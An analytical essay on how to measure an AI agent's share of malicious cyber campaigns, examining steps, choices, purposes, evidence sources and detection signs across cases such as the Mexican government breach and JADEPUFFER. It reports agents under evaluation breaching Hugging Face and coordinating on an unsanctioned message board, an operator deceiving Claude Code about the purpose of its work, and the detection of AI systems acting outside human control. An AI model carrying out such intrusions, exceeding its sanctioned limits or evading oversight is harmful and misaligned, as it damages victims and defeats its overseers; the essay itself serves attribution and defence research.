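# Measuring how much of a malicious campaign an AI agent carried out and decided

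## What it means to say an AI agent performed or decided part of an attack

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, often to steal or destroy information. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have published reports of attacks in which an AI system did much of the work that human hackers used to do. Many sum up the system's part in a figure or phrase, such as 80 to 90 percent of a campaign, 75 percent of commands, or "no human in the loop".

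Attackers have long used software, but until recently a person decided when to run it and what to do with the result. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes older hacking tools as passive instruments of their operator's intent, and contrasts them with AI agents that adapt their tactics and work through an attack over many steps. Passive tools did not raise the question of how much of an attack to attribute to the software, but agents do, and answering it involves several separate questions.

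### The agent and its scaffold

There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and compare two current company definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a simpler definition, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This is easy to apply to millions of records, but it groups a program that looks up one web page with one that spends a night inside a company's network. For attacks, it is more useful to define an agent narrowly, as an AI model that runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on the results without a new instruction for each step.

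The model at the centre of an AI agent is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. The tools are mostly ordinary programs, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line.

A person writes a prompt that states a task or a goal. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model with a list of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them, for instance to run a particular command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output to the model, which uses it to produce the next request. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, hits a limit, or reaches a point where the scaffold waits for a person's approval.

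How often the scaffold waits for a person's approval depends on its settings. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user approves each action by default. But Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The same commands can therefore run with a person approving every step or none of them.

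The traces of each turn of the loop may be spread across several places. The model provider may hold the prompts and tool requests, the operator's machine holds the scaffold and its output, and the victim's systems record connections and commands. The provider therefore sees only part of the activity. Anthropic could not reliably group separate requests from its business customers into sessions, and it warned that an agent that looks autonomous in Anthropic's logs may have a person reviewing its results out of view.

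### The phases of an intrusion

An intrusion, meaning a break-in at one victim, usually goes through the same few phases. The attackers choose a target. They carry out reconnaissance, finding out what computers and services the target runs and where the weak points might be. They gain entry through a software flaw or with a stolen password. From the first machine they move through the network towards the systems that hold what they want, usually collecting more passwords on the way. Then they copy the data out, damage it, or lock it and demand money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence the "cyberattack chain". Other versions have more or fewer phases.

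A campaign is all the activity that one operator, the person or group directing the agent, aims at one or more victims for one purpose. It can contain dozens of intrusions, some of which never get past reconnaissance.

The espionage campaign behind the figure of 80 to 90 percent shows how human operators and an AI agent can carry out different phases of an attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators, whom the company believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They built a scaffold around Claude Code and misled the model about the purpose of the work. The agent then surveyed the targets' systems and reported back, tested for weaknesses, collected passwords, copied out data, sorted it by intelligence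 value and wrote up its work. At several points it returned to the operators for review. The attack succeeded in a few cases.

### Steps, choices and purposes

A percentage given for an AI agent's share of a malicious campaign can describe who carried out the steps, who made the choices, or whose purpose the attack served. Readers can easily take it to describe all three.

A step is whatever unit the investigator counts, such as a command, a request to a server or a completed task. A choice counts as a decision when two or more options were available and what happened next depended on which one was taken. An agent can decide something in this sense whether or not it has a mind. The purpose of an attack is what somebody wanted it to achieve.

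Suppose a man who wants data to sell picks a firm, types its name and a one-sentence goal into an agent, and goes out. Over the next six hours, the agent runs 400 commands. It maps the firm's systems, chooses one of several ways in, decides which machines to move to, and picks the customer database over the payroll. Before any data leaves the firm's network, the scaffold pauses and requests the man's approval, which he gives on his phone.

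If his instruction and his tap count as one step each, the agent carried out 400 of 402 steps, or 99.5 percent, which is the figure a headline would most likely report. Perhaps five choices shaped the outcome: which firm, which way in, which machines, which data, and whether to go through with it. The agent made three of them, or 60 percent. Someone who thought the choice of victim mattered more than the other four combined would put the agent's share below half while agreeing on all the facts. The purpose was the man's throughout.

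The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If the man had asked a chatbot what to do at every turn and typed each command himself, the AI would have carried out none of the steps but made most of the same choices.

The same gap appears in ordinary use of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and assigned each one to the person or the agent. Planning decisions set the goal, the general approach and the test for when the work is finished. Execution decisions settle details, such as which commands to run or which files to edit. On average, the agent made about 80 percent of the execution decisions but only 30 percent of the planning decisions. Each prompt set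 off around ten actions by the agent, so if a prompt counts as one human step, the agent carried out about 91 percent of the steps.

The agent's share of the steps also changes very little with who is in charge. Where users kept more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, the agent took about eight actions per prompt. Where the agent made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16. If each prompt counts as one step by the user, the agent performed 89 percent of the steps in the first case and 94 percent in the second. These figures come from sessions of coding and office work, and a model labeled the transcripts. Anthropic also left out runs that went ahead without a person at the keyboard, which are probably the ones most like an automated attack. Still, there is no obvious reason why a count of steps would track control any better in a break-in.

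Purpose gets less attention than steps or choices because it is usually obvious who wanted the result. Two news stories from November 2026, both based on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), illustrate this. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, used the phrase "no human in the loop", while Otto (2026) mentioned both the hackers and the automation in the headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. These descriptions are consistent because the automation covered the steps and the approvals, while the hackers still wanted the result.

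A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder case. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, reports that in July 2026 the company disclosed an intrusion that an agent system had driven from start to finish through thousands of actions, and that the agents were models under evaluation. The account includes no human attacker. One could trace the purpose to the people who set the test, or to the goal of the test as the models pursued it, or conclude that the intrusion served nobody's purpose in the ordinary sense. The case is not isolated, since Anthropic reported three more incidents of the same kind within days.

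### Who uses the figures

Different readers want such a figure for different reasons, and the reason determines which of the questions they need answered.

Researchers who study what AI can do look mainly at the steps it carries out. Bengio and colleagues cite the 80 to 90 percent figure as evidence of how far automation has gone. They say this matters because human labour limits how many attacks a group can run, and full automation would remove that limit. In February 2026 they also wrote that nobody had reported an AI system conducting an attack from end to end in the real world, partly because agents lost track of long sequences of actions. The events of July and November have made that statement out of date. But even for judging what AI can do, the share of steps alone is weak evidence. An agent that carried out 95 percent of a campaign made up of routine scanning has demonstrated less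 than one that found a single difficult way in without help.

Responsibility depends instead on choices and purposes. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* warns that people who delegate work to agents may also delegate critical decisions, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Bengio and colleagues list liability for harm that agents cause as an open problem for policymakers, especially where several agents interact. The problem is acute in the law of armed conflict. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack for that time, and part of the test is whether the civilian's act directly caused the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers a civilian who gives an agent only a goal and leaves the operative decisions to it. That person may carry out almost none of the steps, and counting commands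 will not settle whether the causation was direct.

Defenders want to know what an automated attack looks like while it is under way, but the individual steps give them little help. In the interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, practitioners saw almost no observable difference between an autonomous agent and a human-directed one at the level of single actions, such as the response to one firewall block. Odd decisions did stand out. One interviewee described an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository, which he thought no rational human attacker would do.

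Speed also matters to defenders. *BlueSTAR* points out that security teams have automated attack detection and scripted responses, but that people still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy, a division of labor that was sound while attacks moved at human speed. Such a team can defend much more easily against an attack that pauses overnight for someone's approval than against one that never pauses, even if the agent performs 99 percent of the steps in both.

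Policymakers need something from all of these readers because they have to decide whether to restrict a model, who should be liable, and which actions should require a person's consent. Rules are easier to base on categories than on percentages, and the categories now in use come from an older line of research.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and ignoring the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, to provide a basis for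 deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from there to the levels of driving automation, which it cites as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation, and then to AI agents. For agents it adopts the scheme in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng and colleagues (2025), whose five levels are defined by the user's role: the user directs every action, works alongside the agent, advises it, approves its riskier actions, or only observes. The OECD has its own categories for AI incidents.

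A level describes who may act and who has to ask, whereas a share describes what happened, as one count divided by another. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the man who taps yes on his phone is an approver whether the agent runs 40 commands or 4,000, but the agent's share of the steps would be 95 percent in the first case and 99.95 percent in the second. Levels are ordered, but the distance between them is not fixed, so a campaign at level four is not twice as automated as one at level two, and an average level of 3.7 across a year's incidents has no clear meaning.

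An agent's level of autonomy can vary between phases of a campaign. In the 2025 espionage case, people chose the targets, while the agent carried out the reconnaissance largely on its own. Anyone who assigns that campaign a single level has to choose which phase it describes, and should say so.

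## Gathering the record and telling AI actions from human ones

Any estimate of the AI's share of a campaign phase depends on the evidence from that phase. Investigators draw on four kinds of record: the logs of the company that runs the AI model, files from the operator's own machines, data from the victim's systems, and the code and configuration that attackers leave behind. Few investigations have all four. When the prompts are missing, as they usually are for victims, investigators have to infer from the remaining traces whether an AI or a person was acting.

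### Four kinds of record

When an agent uses a commercial model, the provider's logs hold the operator's instructions and the agent's requests in order, which makes them the best single source for telling the two apart. Anthropic wrote its account of the 2025 espionage campaign as the provider. OpenAI had an unusually full record of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because the agents were its own and the incident began in its test environment. Its technical report states that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and that the research model did most of the work. The report also traces the agents' unexpected messages to one another back to May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that AI evaluation group and a contractor from Redwood Research, examines how the agents coordinated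 over several days on an unsanctioned message board.

In a criminal case the provider sees much less, because its logs cover only its own models and attackers mix models. In a report on detecting offensive agents for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers already spread their steps across models and vendors, as in the breach of Mexican government and water utilities. They argue that if this continues, no single observer will hold enough data. If one vendor's model makes 500 tool requests in a campaign and another's makes 1,500, each vendor can truthfully report that its model carried out nearly every step in its logs, and neither knows the total. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no provider log.

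Stolen access causes a different problem. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion in which the attacker stole the victim's cloud keys and used them to run AI models on the victim's account. The provider's logs for that account would have listed the victim as the customer.

Material from the operator's side can fill many of these gaps, but investigators mostly get it through the operator's mistakes. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, an agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read its configuration files and the operator's exchanges with the models. These files showed a division of work that no single provider could have seen. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did the reasoning inside an open-source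 scaffold called Hermes Agent. Claude Code tested connections, and there were signs of two more coding agents. The operator attempted more than 460 targets, using both automated and manual work, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. An operator's log is good evidence of an attempt, but investigators usually have to ask the victim whether it succeeded.

Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyzed a large collection of prompt logs that Cisco Talos, a security research group, gathered from attackers' machines. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex create these logs automatically. The collection is biased because careful attackers are less likely to be in it. Much of the recorded activity is preparation, such as writing malware or looking for vulnerabilities, so a count of prompts would mix work done before an attack with work done during one. The logs also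 omit anything the operator typed in another window.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026), which tries to identify an attacker's model and scaffold from the victim's side alone, lists what a defender can observe: the network requests that reach the target and, if the attacker manages to run code there, the commands. The defender cannot see the model's internal state, its messages or its tool calls. The requests and commands are enough to count the steps inside one victim's network fairly well. They give almost no information about human approval, because an hour's silence could mean that a person was thinking, that the scaffold had crashed or that the agent was busy with another victim.

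Defenders can record more by setting up honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract and study attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents. However, *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy it has selected, whereas an agent can treat signs of deception as a reason to go elsewhere. Honeypot data may therefore over-represent agents that miss those signs.

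Recovered code and configuration are evidence of what somebody built. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in June 2025. It queried a language model during the attack and got its commands from the replies. An investigator with a copy of the program can tell that it queried a model, but not what the model replied. Similarly, if the files of a framework like the one Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 contained no approval step, that would not establish how anyone ran it.

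Statements inside the code need checking too. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack, captured by the cloud security firm Sysdig, on a production database. According to a comment in the attacker's code, the victim's data had already been backed up to a particular server, but Sysdig found no evidence that any data had gone there. Relying on the comment would have meant counting a theft that may never have happened.

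| Record | Steps one can count | Decisions and human checkpoints one can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | Prompts and tool requests to that provider's models | Instructions and approvals that pass through the conversation with the model | Other vendors' models, manual work, often the effect on the victim |
| Operator's machines | Prompts, commands and attempted targets, across vendors | Instructions and approvals, if the scaffold kept them | Deleted or unlogged work, the effect on victims, careful operators |
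| Victim's telemetry | Requests and commands that reached this victim | Changes of course, but not who chose them | Prompts, approvals, work on other victims |
| Recovered code and configuration | Tools, functions and planned stages | Approval steps and standing instructions in the design | Whether anyone ran it, how often, and with what result |

The Hugging Face incident is a rare case in which both the victim and the company behind the agents published accounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the two ways in, the movement from system to system and some of the commands, partly with the help of an open AI model. An analyst could count steps from that. The explanation of why the agents were there came from OpenAI, and SC Media UK reported it under the headline *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents*. An analyst with only Hugging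 Face's account would have had good reason to look for a criminal operator, though there was none.

### Signs of an AI when the prompts are missing

Without prompts, an investigator has to rule out both a person at a keyboard and an ordinary program that runs a fixed sequence. Great speed counts against a person, and a sensible change of plan after a setback counts against a program. Since either feature alone leaves one of those explanations open, an AI agent becomes the best explanation when the same stretch of activity has both.

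In the JADEPUFFER case, Sysdig had no prompts, but it did have more than 600 payloads, the pieces of code that the attacker sent to the compromised machines to run. The attacker created an administrator account, and at 19:34:36 a login with it failed. Twelve seconds later the attacker was testing two possible causes at once. At 19:35:07 a new payload deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method, and eleven seconds after that the login worked. Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write the 15 lines of code that fixed it. Someone could in principle have prepared the second version beforehand. But similar corrections recurred throughout the session, each specific to the error before it, and it is unlikely that someone prepared them all.

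Clark also cites the attacker's response to text planted on the target. In sessions weeks apart, the attacker took an action that made sense only if something had understood the text. A conventional scanner would not do this, but a person might, so the finding is most useful when combined with the timing.

None of this shows what the operator had asked for. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that is a common example in developer documentation but also a live wallet. Either the model reproduced the address from its training data or the operator supplied it, and Clark could not tell which without the agent's configuration. Sysdig also never saw where the attacker got the password for the main target, the production database. If the operator supplied it, a person probably picked that target, and the 600 payloads do not include the most important choice in the attack.

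This gap explains a disagreement about the case. Clark calls it a complete extortion operation that a model drove from end to end. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel, who objects that a human operator directed the model. Walton thinks the operator was unskilled, because nobody stored the key that would have unlocked the victim's data. There is good evidence for Clark's view that the model carried out the steps, at least once the attack had begun, but it does not settle who directed them. The lost key is also ambiguous, because the operator may have forgotten to ask the agent to store it, or the agent may have ignored the request.

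Comments in an attacker's code are better evidence that a model wrote the code than that an agent ran the attack. Comments in the JADEPUFFER payloads explained the code's purpose, including why particular databases were worth destroying. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, calls such comments, along with embedded reasoning and unusual sequences of tools, increasingly reliable signals that an autonomous agent drove an attack. He adds that the comments would take attackers a lot of effort to remove systematically. But a person can run an AI-written script by hand a month later, and using AI as a software engineer was one of the three main kinds of activity in the Talos logs. Trent does not report how often the same comments appear in attacks that people ran. Comments in throwaway commands written for one moment in an intrusion are better evidence of an agent than comments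 in a finished tool.

Noisy activity is even weaker evidence of an AI agent. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for bursts of requests, rapid switches between refused and accepted ones, and many logins in parallel, but ordinary password-guessing software produces much of this too. The choice of tools doesn't help much either. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) report that the attackers' agents in the campaigns they tracked for Unit 42 used standard tools, although the agents left distinct operational traces.

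Some traces come from the scaffold and are more direct. In the intrusion with the stolen cloud keys, Unit 42 observed parallel calls to several AI models and structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions. A script does not need such files. Unit 42 also lists leftover Python caches and paired asset folders as indicators, though a legitimate developer's machine is likely to contain many Python caches too.

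An attacker's agent that runs on the victim's AI account is also hard to pick out, because the victim's own staff call AI models all day. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts to security teams rose by 685 percent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 percent of them were noise.

### What practitioners expect

*Signals in the Noise* ranks these signs by how much practitioners trust them. The study drew on 14 expert interviews, but only three of the experts assessed its framework for interpreting an attacker's behavior (timing, decisions and output).

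All three doubted that timing could reliably distinguish AI actions from human ones. One recalled that defenders used to spot automated attacks by their perfectly regular rhythm, until attackers began to randomize it and defenders had to look for the randomizing instead. Another expected a rogue AI to work office hours if that helped it hide. The third thought an agent might not need to disguise its timing, since with no deadline it could split a large task into steps whose pace looked human.

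As the previous section described, they found individual decisions hard to interpret, but they thought a whole campaign might reveal more. Human criminals tend to buy stolen passwords or share infrastructure, which leaves traces on underground markets. An agent that does everything itself leaves no such traces, but their absence is hard to rely on as evidence because an investigator may have missed them.

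The experts trusted the amount of output most as a sign of an AI agent. People have limited time and do roughly the minimum that works, whereas an agent tends to do far more than the task requires. One expert contrasted a person who disguises a single function in a program with an AI that disguises the whole codebase. He and another expert also pointed to methods out of proportion to the goal, such as government-level techniques used on a trivial target.

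This is weak support for any method of classifying steps, because it consists of three people's opinions and nobody tested the framework against recorded attacks. When the study appeared in June 2026, its experts knew of no confirmed case of an AI mounting a rogue attack on its own. The Hugging Face incident followed within weeks and would be a natural first test. The framework also aims to distinguish an AI acting on its own from one that a person directs. That is a different question from whether an AI or a person carried out a given step. For example, an agent will still do over-thorough work when a person directs it closely.

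In an attack Unit 42 investigated, the attacker's agents left behind an 80-page technical audit of the victim's security, with dozens of findings they had exploited. Unit 42 reports that the attacker told the agent to write the audit, although by the experts' reasoning, so much output for an extortion attempt would point to an AI acting on its own.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues are more pessimistic, describing understanding of the signatures and behavior of offensive agents as "almost entirely lacking". They expect agents to vary their methods so much that any recognizable signature will be short-lived. That would be a serious problem because, according to *Signals in the Noise*, human-written signatures for known threats have historically worked better than automated searches for unusual activity.

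### Testing the inference from speed

The intrusion that Unit 42 described in September 2026 is a useful test of how much one can infer from an attack's speed. The attacker broke in through an exposed interface, mapped the internal network, searched code repositories for passwords and took over the system that stored the company's secrets. This took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need around two weeks.

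The attack was about 34 times as fast if two weeks means 336 hours of calendar time, and eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Both figures depend on a professional judgment about how long people would have taken, since no human team attacked the same network for comparison. Unit 42 also counted more than 50 distinct techniques, or roughly one every 12 minutes. A few skilled people with prepared tools could perhaps keep that up for a day, especially if they worked in parallel as the agents did. The total duration is therefore weaker evidence of an AI than the 31 seconds between an error and its specific correction in the JADEPUFFER case, which was too short for a person to have written the fix.

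The benchmark for human speed is also changing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a Palo Alto Networks finding that in 2025 the fastest quarter of attackers copied out data four times as quickly as a year earlier. They read this as an early effect of AI, which may be right. Any comparison with "normal" human speed therefore depends on the norm's year and on how many of the attackers behind it already had AI help.

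Unit 42 had evidence besides speed that AI agents did the work. The attacker said so during the ransom negotiations, and the model calls and handover files support this. The attacker's claim deserves some suspicion, because a person demanding a ransom gains from seeming formidable, but those records do not depend on it.

Even if agents did nearly all the work, ten hours left ample time for human decisions. Ten approvals of five minutes each would have taken less than an hour. Unit 42 says in its opening sentence that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but in the caption to its diagram of the attack it says that the human actor set objectives and made the consequential decisions. The two statements are consistent if "autonomously" refers to carrying out the steps.

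### From signs to labels

To turn signs of an agent's involvement into a count, an investigator needs to know how often each sign appears with and without an agent. Suppose a certain style of comment appears in 90 percent of intrusions that agents carry out and in 10 percent of the rest. If agents carry out half of all intrusions, an intrusion with such comments has a 90 percent chance of being an agent's work. If agents carry out one intrusion in twenty, the chance falls to about 32 percent, because most of the intrusions with such comments are then false matches.

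Nobody has good values for these quantities. One of the experts in *Signals in the Noise* explained that security teams do not record whether an attack involved AI, because the answer makes no difference to stopping it. Until they do, an investigator can at least keep direct evidence apart from inference. Say a victim's systems recorded 1,000 commands. The provider's logs match 600 of them, another 250 are rapid and specific corrections of the kind in the JADEPUFFER case, and 150 have no distinguishing features. The agent's work share is at least 60 percent and possibly 100. An investigator who infers that the agent also made the 250 corrections can raise the lower bound to 85 percent, but publishing 85 percent as the answer would assume that a person typed the other 150 commands.

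## Counting the work the agent did

Work share is the fraction of a campaign's steps that the agent carried out, or A / (A + H), where A is the number of steps carried out by the agent and H the number carried out by people. It is hard to decide what counts as a step and which steps belong in the total. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) mentions a researcher who found a 13-year-old flaw in a widely used server program and credited roughly 80 percent of the work to Claude and the rest to his own refinement. He may well be right, but without a defined unit of work, nobody can repeat the estimate or compare it with another.

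### Units of activity

The smallest practical unit is a single request to a computer. Victims' systems record requests automatically, so they are easy to count, but scanning requests far outnumber all others. A single command can check every network port (a numbered channel for connections) on a machine, which takes more than 65,000 messages, while the request that gets the attacker in counts as one. The agent's share of requests therefore mostly reflects whether it ran the scanner.

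Commands are a better unit, because people and agents both issue them and the operator's machine often keeps a list. But failed attempts inflate the agent's share. In August 2026, the security company Gambit Security reported that a ransomware gang called Aur0ra, or Aurora, had used the coding agent Cursor against its victims. Coker (2026), in *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, quotes Gambit's finding that most commands did not achieve their objective on the first try, so the agent kept revising and retrying them.

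Suppose a person and an agent each complete five tasks, and the person needs one command per task while the agent needs four. The agent did half the work but ran 80 percent of the commands. If it had needed nine commands per task, its share would have been 90 percent. Leaving out failed commands would fix this, but it would also discard real work, since attackers learn from failures. It is probably best to report the share both with and without failed commands. Counting lines instead of commands can understate the agent's share, because ten commands joined on one line may count as one step, and the agent may join more commands per line than the person does.

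Retries and chaining don't affect the count if the unit is a completed task, such as finding an administrator's password. But an analyst has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and who gets credit when the agent and a person both contributed. According to Coker, the Aur0ra operators sometimes gave the agent only an objective, such as finding out what rights a user had. At other times they named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an attack plan generated earlier. Crediting the agent with the whole task in both cases hides a large difference in how much the person contributed. Some of the agent's tasks produced only a report of failed attempts, so they add many commands to its total but no completed tasks. The safest procedure is to list the tasks before looking at who did them, and to have two analysts separately decide who did each one.

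A technique is a type of method, such as guessing passwords or copying data out through a web service. Security firms classify techniques using shared catalogues, the best known being MITRE ATT&CK. Each technique counts once however often the attacker uses it, so scanning and retries no longer inflate the count. Trying many different techniques does inflate it, since an agent that tries 50 and succeeds with two still scores 50. Breaking in through 20 different software flaws may count as a single technique, which understates the share of whoever did that work.

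Techniques are still useful for describing who did what. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report for the security firm Bitdefender, describes a ransomware attack as a hybrid, with a human operator at the keyboard in some parts and an agent running in a loop in others. For a case like that, a list of techniques marked "person", "agent" or "both" is more informative than a percentage.

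### Time and results

Another approach is to measure the agent's share of the total time. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands at ten seconds each, which takes a little under three hours, and its operator spends ten hours reading the output and deciding what to do. The agent's share of the clock time is about 22 percent. But if each command would have taken a person three minutes, the agent did 50 hours' worth of human work, and its share of the combined 60 hours is 83 percent. Clock time makes a fast agent's contribution look small, and it is ambiguous when agents run in parallel, because three agents working for two hours may count as two hours or six.

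Human hours saved is closer to what most people mean by "how much of the work", but it depends on who you imagine doing the work instead. An expert might have needed half as long as someone less skilled, and a beginner might never have finished, which leaves the hours saved undefined. The measure also counts work that nobody would have bothered to do. The 80-page audit that agents wrote in the intrusion Unit 42 investigated would have taken a consultant days, but the attacker probably wouldn't have hired one.

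*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports on another of Gambit's cases, in which an operator used three open-source scaffolds to attack online retailers. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. If each project targeted one company, about 26 percent of the attempts worked. If the cost of around $25 is per attempt, each compromised company cost about $97.

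The evidence for results can also vary in reliability. Gambit relied partly on stolen data it found on the operator's server and card-stealing code it verified on victims' websites, but also on logs and claims written by the AI. Like the backup comment in the JADEPUFFER code, such claims may be false and inflate the count.

Results are also nearly impossible to divide between a person and an agent. Without the operator there would have been no attacks on the retailers, and without the agents the operator could hardly have attacked tens of companies a day. If each gets credit for every result that depended on it, both get 100 percent. Results are a good measure of how much harm a campaign did and how cheaply, but not of what share of the work the agent did.

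### The automation baseline

Ordinary software was carrying out most of the raw operations in cyberattacks long before AI agents existed. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, makes this point in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), a blog post that argues against security companies presenting "machine speed" as new. His examples include WannaCry and the Morris worm of 1988. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, so once it is loose, its automated share is close to 100 percent and its AI share is zero. These examples show that the automated share of an attack doesn't measure how much an AI agent did. They don't show that agents add nothing, since an agent can change its plan and a worm follows a fixed sequence.

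Check Point Research describes the Bissa scanner, a recent example involving AI, as a mass-exploitation platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises across millions of scanned addresses. The scanner did the scanning, and the operator used Claude Code and a second agent to read its code, fix problems and pick out the most valuable access. The DFIR Report, whose researchers found the operator's exposed server, also says the agents helped with troubleshooting and refinement.

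Suppose that in a campaign like this the scanner sends two million requests, the agent runs 5,000 commands and the operator runs 500. The agent's share is 0.25 percent if its commands are divided by the total number of requests and commands. Its share is 99.98 percent if it is also credited with the scanner's requests because it tuned the scanner. If the scanner's requests are excluded, its share is 5,000 out of 5,500, or 91 percent.

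The 91 percent is the most useful of these figures because it compares the agent with the person whose work it might replace. The rule is to count the launch of an ordinary tool as one step by whoever launched it, and to leave out everything the tool then does by itself. For consistency, the same rule has to apply to the agent's own commands. If an agent tries 300 passwords one at a time and a standard tool would have tried them all from one command, those 300 steps replaced one human step.

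Measuring the agent's work against a baseline takes judgment, whereas anyone can reproduce a raw count. Analysts may disagree about which of the agent's commands a standard tool could have handled, and the answer will change as tools improve. Some of the agent's work may also replace neither a person nor a tool, because nobody would have done it without the agent. Leaving that work out would hide one of the more important effects of AI. These problems are a good reason to list the steps taken by the agent, by people and by ordinary software separately, so that readers who disagree with the baseline can do the count without it.

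### The Mexican government breach

The best-known case with a count of commands is a series of break-ins at nine Mexican government organizations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The organizations included the federal tax authority, the Mexico City civil registry and several state governments. Gambit published its technical report on 10 April 2026, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Its researchers had recovered the prompts and commands from servers the attacker controlled.

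A single operator used two AI systems. Claude Code helped with the break-ins by running commands, writing and fixing attack scripts, and mapping networks. A custom program sent data from compromised servers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis. Check Point Research adds that the operator then used GPT-4.1's output to set tasks for new Claude sessions.

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* quotes totals from Gambit's report of 1,088 prompts from the attacker, 5,317 commands that the AI executed, and 34 sessions. That is about 4.9 commands per prompt, and 156 commands and 32 prompts per session. In Anthropic's study of ordinary Claude Code sessions, each prompt set off around ten actions, which may include file edits as well as commands. Despite this difference in units, there is no sign in these averages that the operator left the agent alone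 for unusually long stretches, though they could hide a few long unattended runs.

The other widely repeated figure is 75 percent. Hackread reports that Claude Code ran around 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers, while SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) gives the figure as the share of "remote command execution" that Claude Code generated. If the 5,317 commands are that 75 percent, there were about 7,089 in total, and the operator ran about 1,772 manually.

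The 5,317 commands and the "around 75 percent" figure may not cover the same set of commands. The natural reading is that they do, since SOCRadar puts them side by side in one sentence and the passage Hackread quotes places the sessions on live victim infrastructure. But neither identifies the 5,317 commands as the numerator of the percentage. A session aimed at a victim can also include commands on the attacker's own machine, for instance to edit a script, and those would not be remote. If only 4,000 of the 5,317 were remote, the operator would have run about 1,333 remote commands rather than 1,772. The two figures may also differ because a command that Claude wrote and the operator pasted in would count as "generated" but not as "ran". Even if the base is the same, "around 75 percent" is rounded and could mean anything from 72.5 to 77.5 percent, which puts the number of manual commands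 between roughly 1,540 and 2,020.

The 75 percent figure also leaves out the prompts. Writing a prompt is work, and the operator had to read what the agent had done before writing most of them. If each of the 1,088 prompts counts as a human step, the total rises to 8,177 and the agent's share falls to 65 percent. Counting them all may overstate the operator's work, though. SOCRadar reports that the attacker had prepared some prompts before the first intrusion, and some later ones presumably contained GPT-4.1's findings, so a prompt may represent anything from several minutes of thought to a few seconds of pasting. I still expect counting them all to be closer to the truth than counting none.

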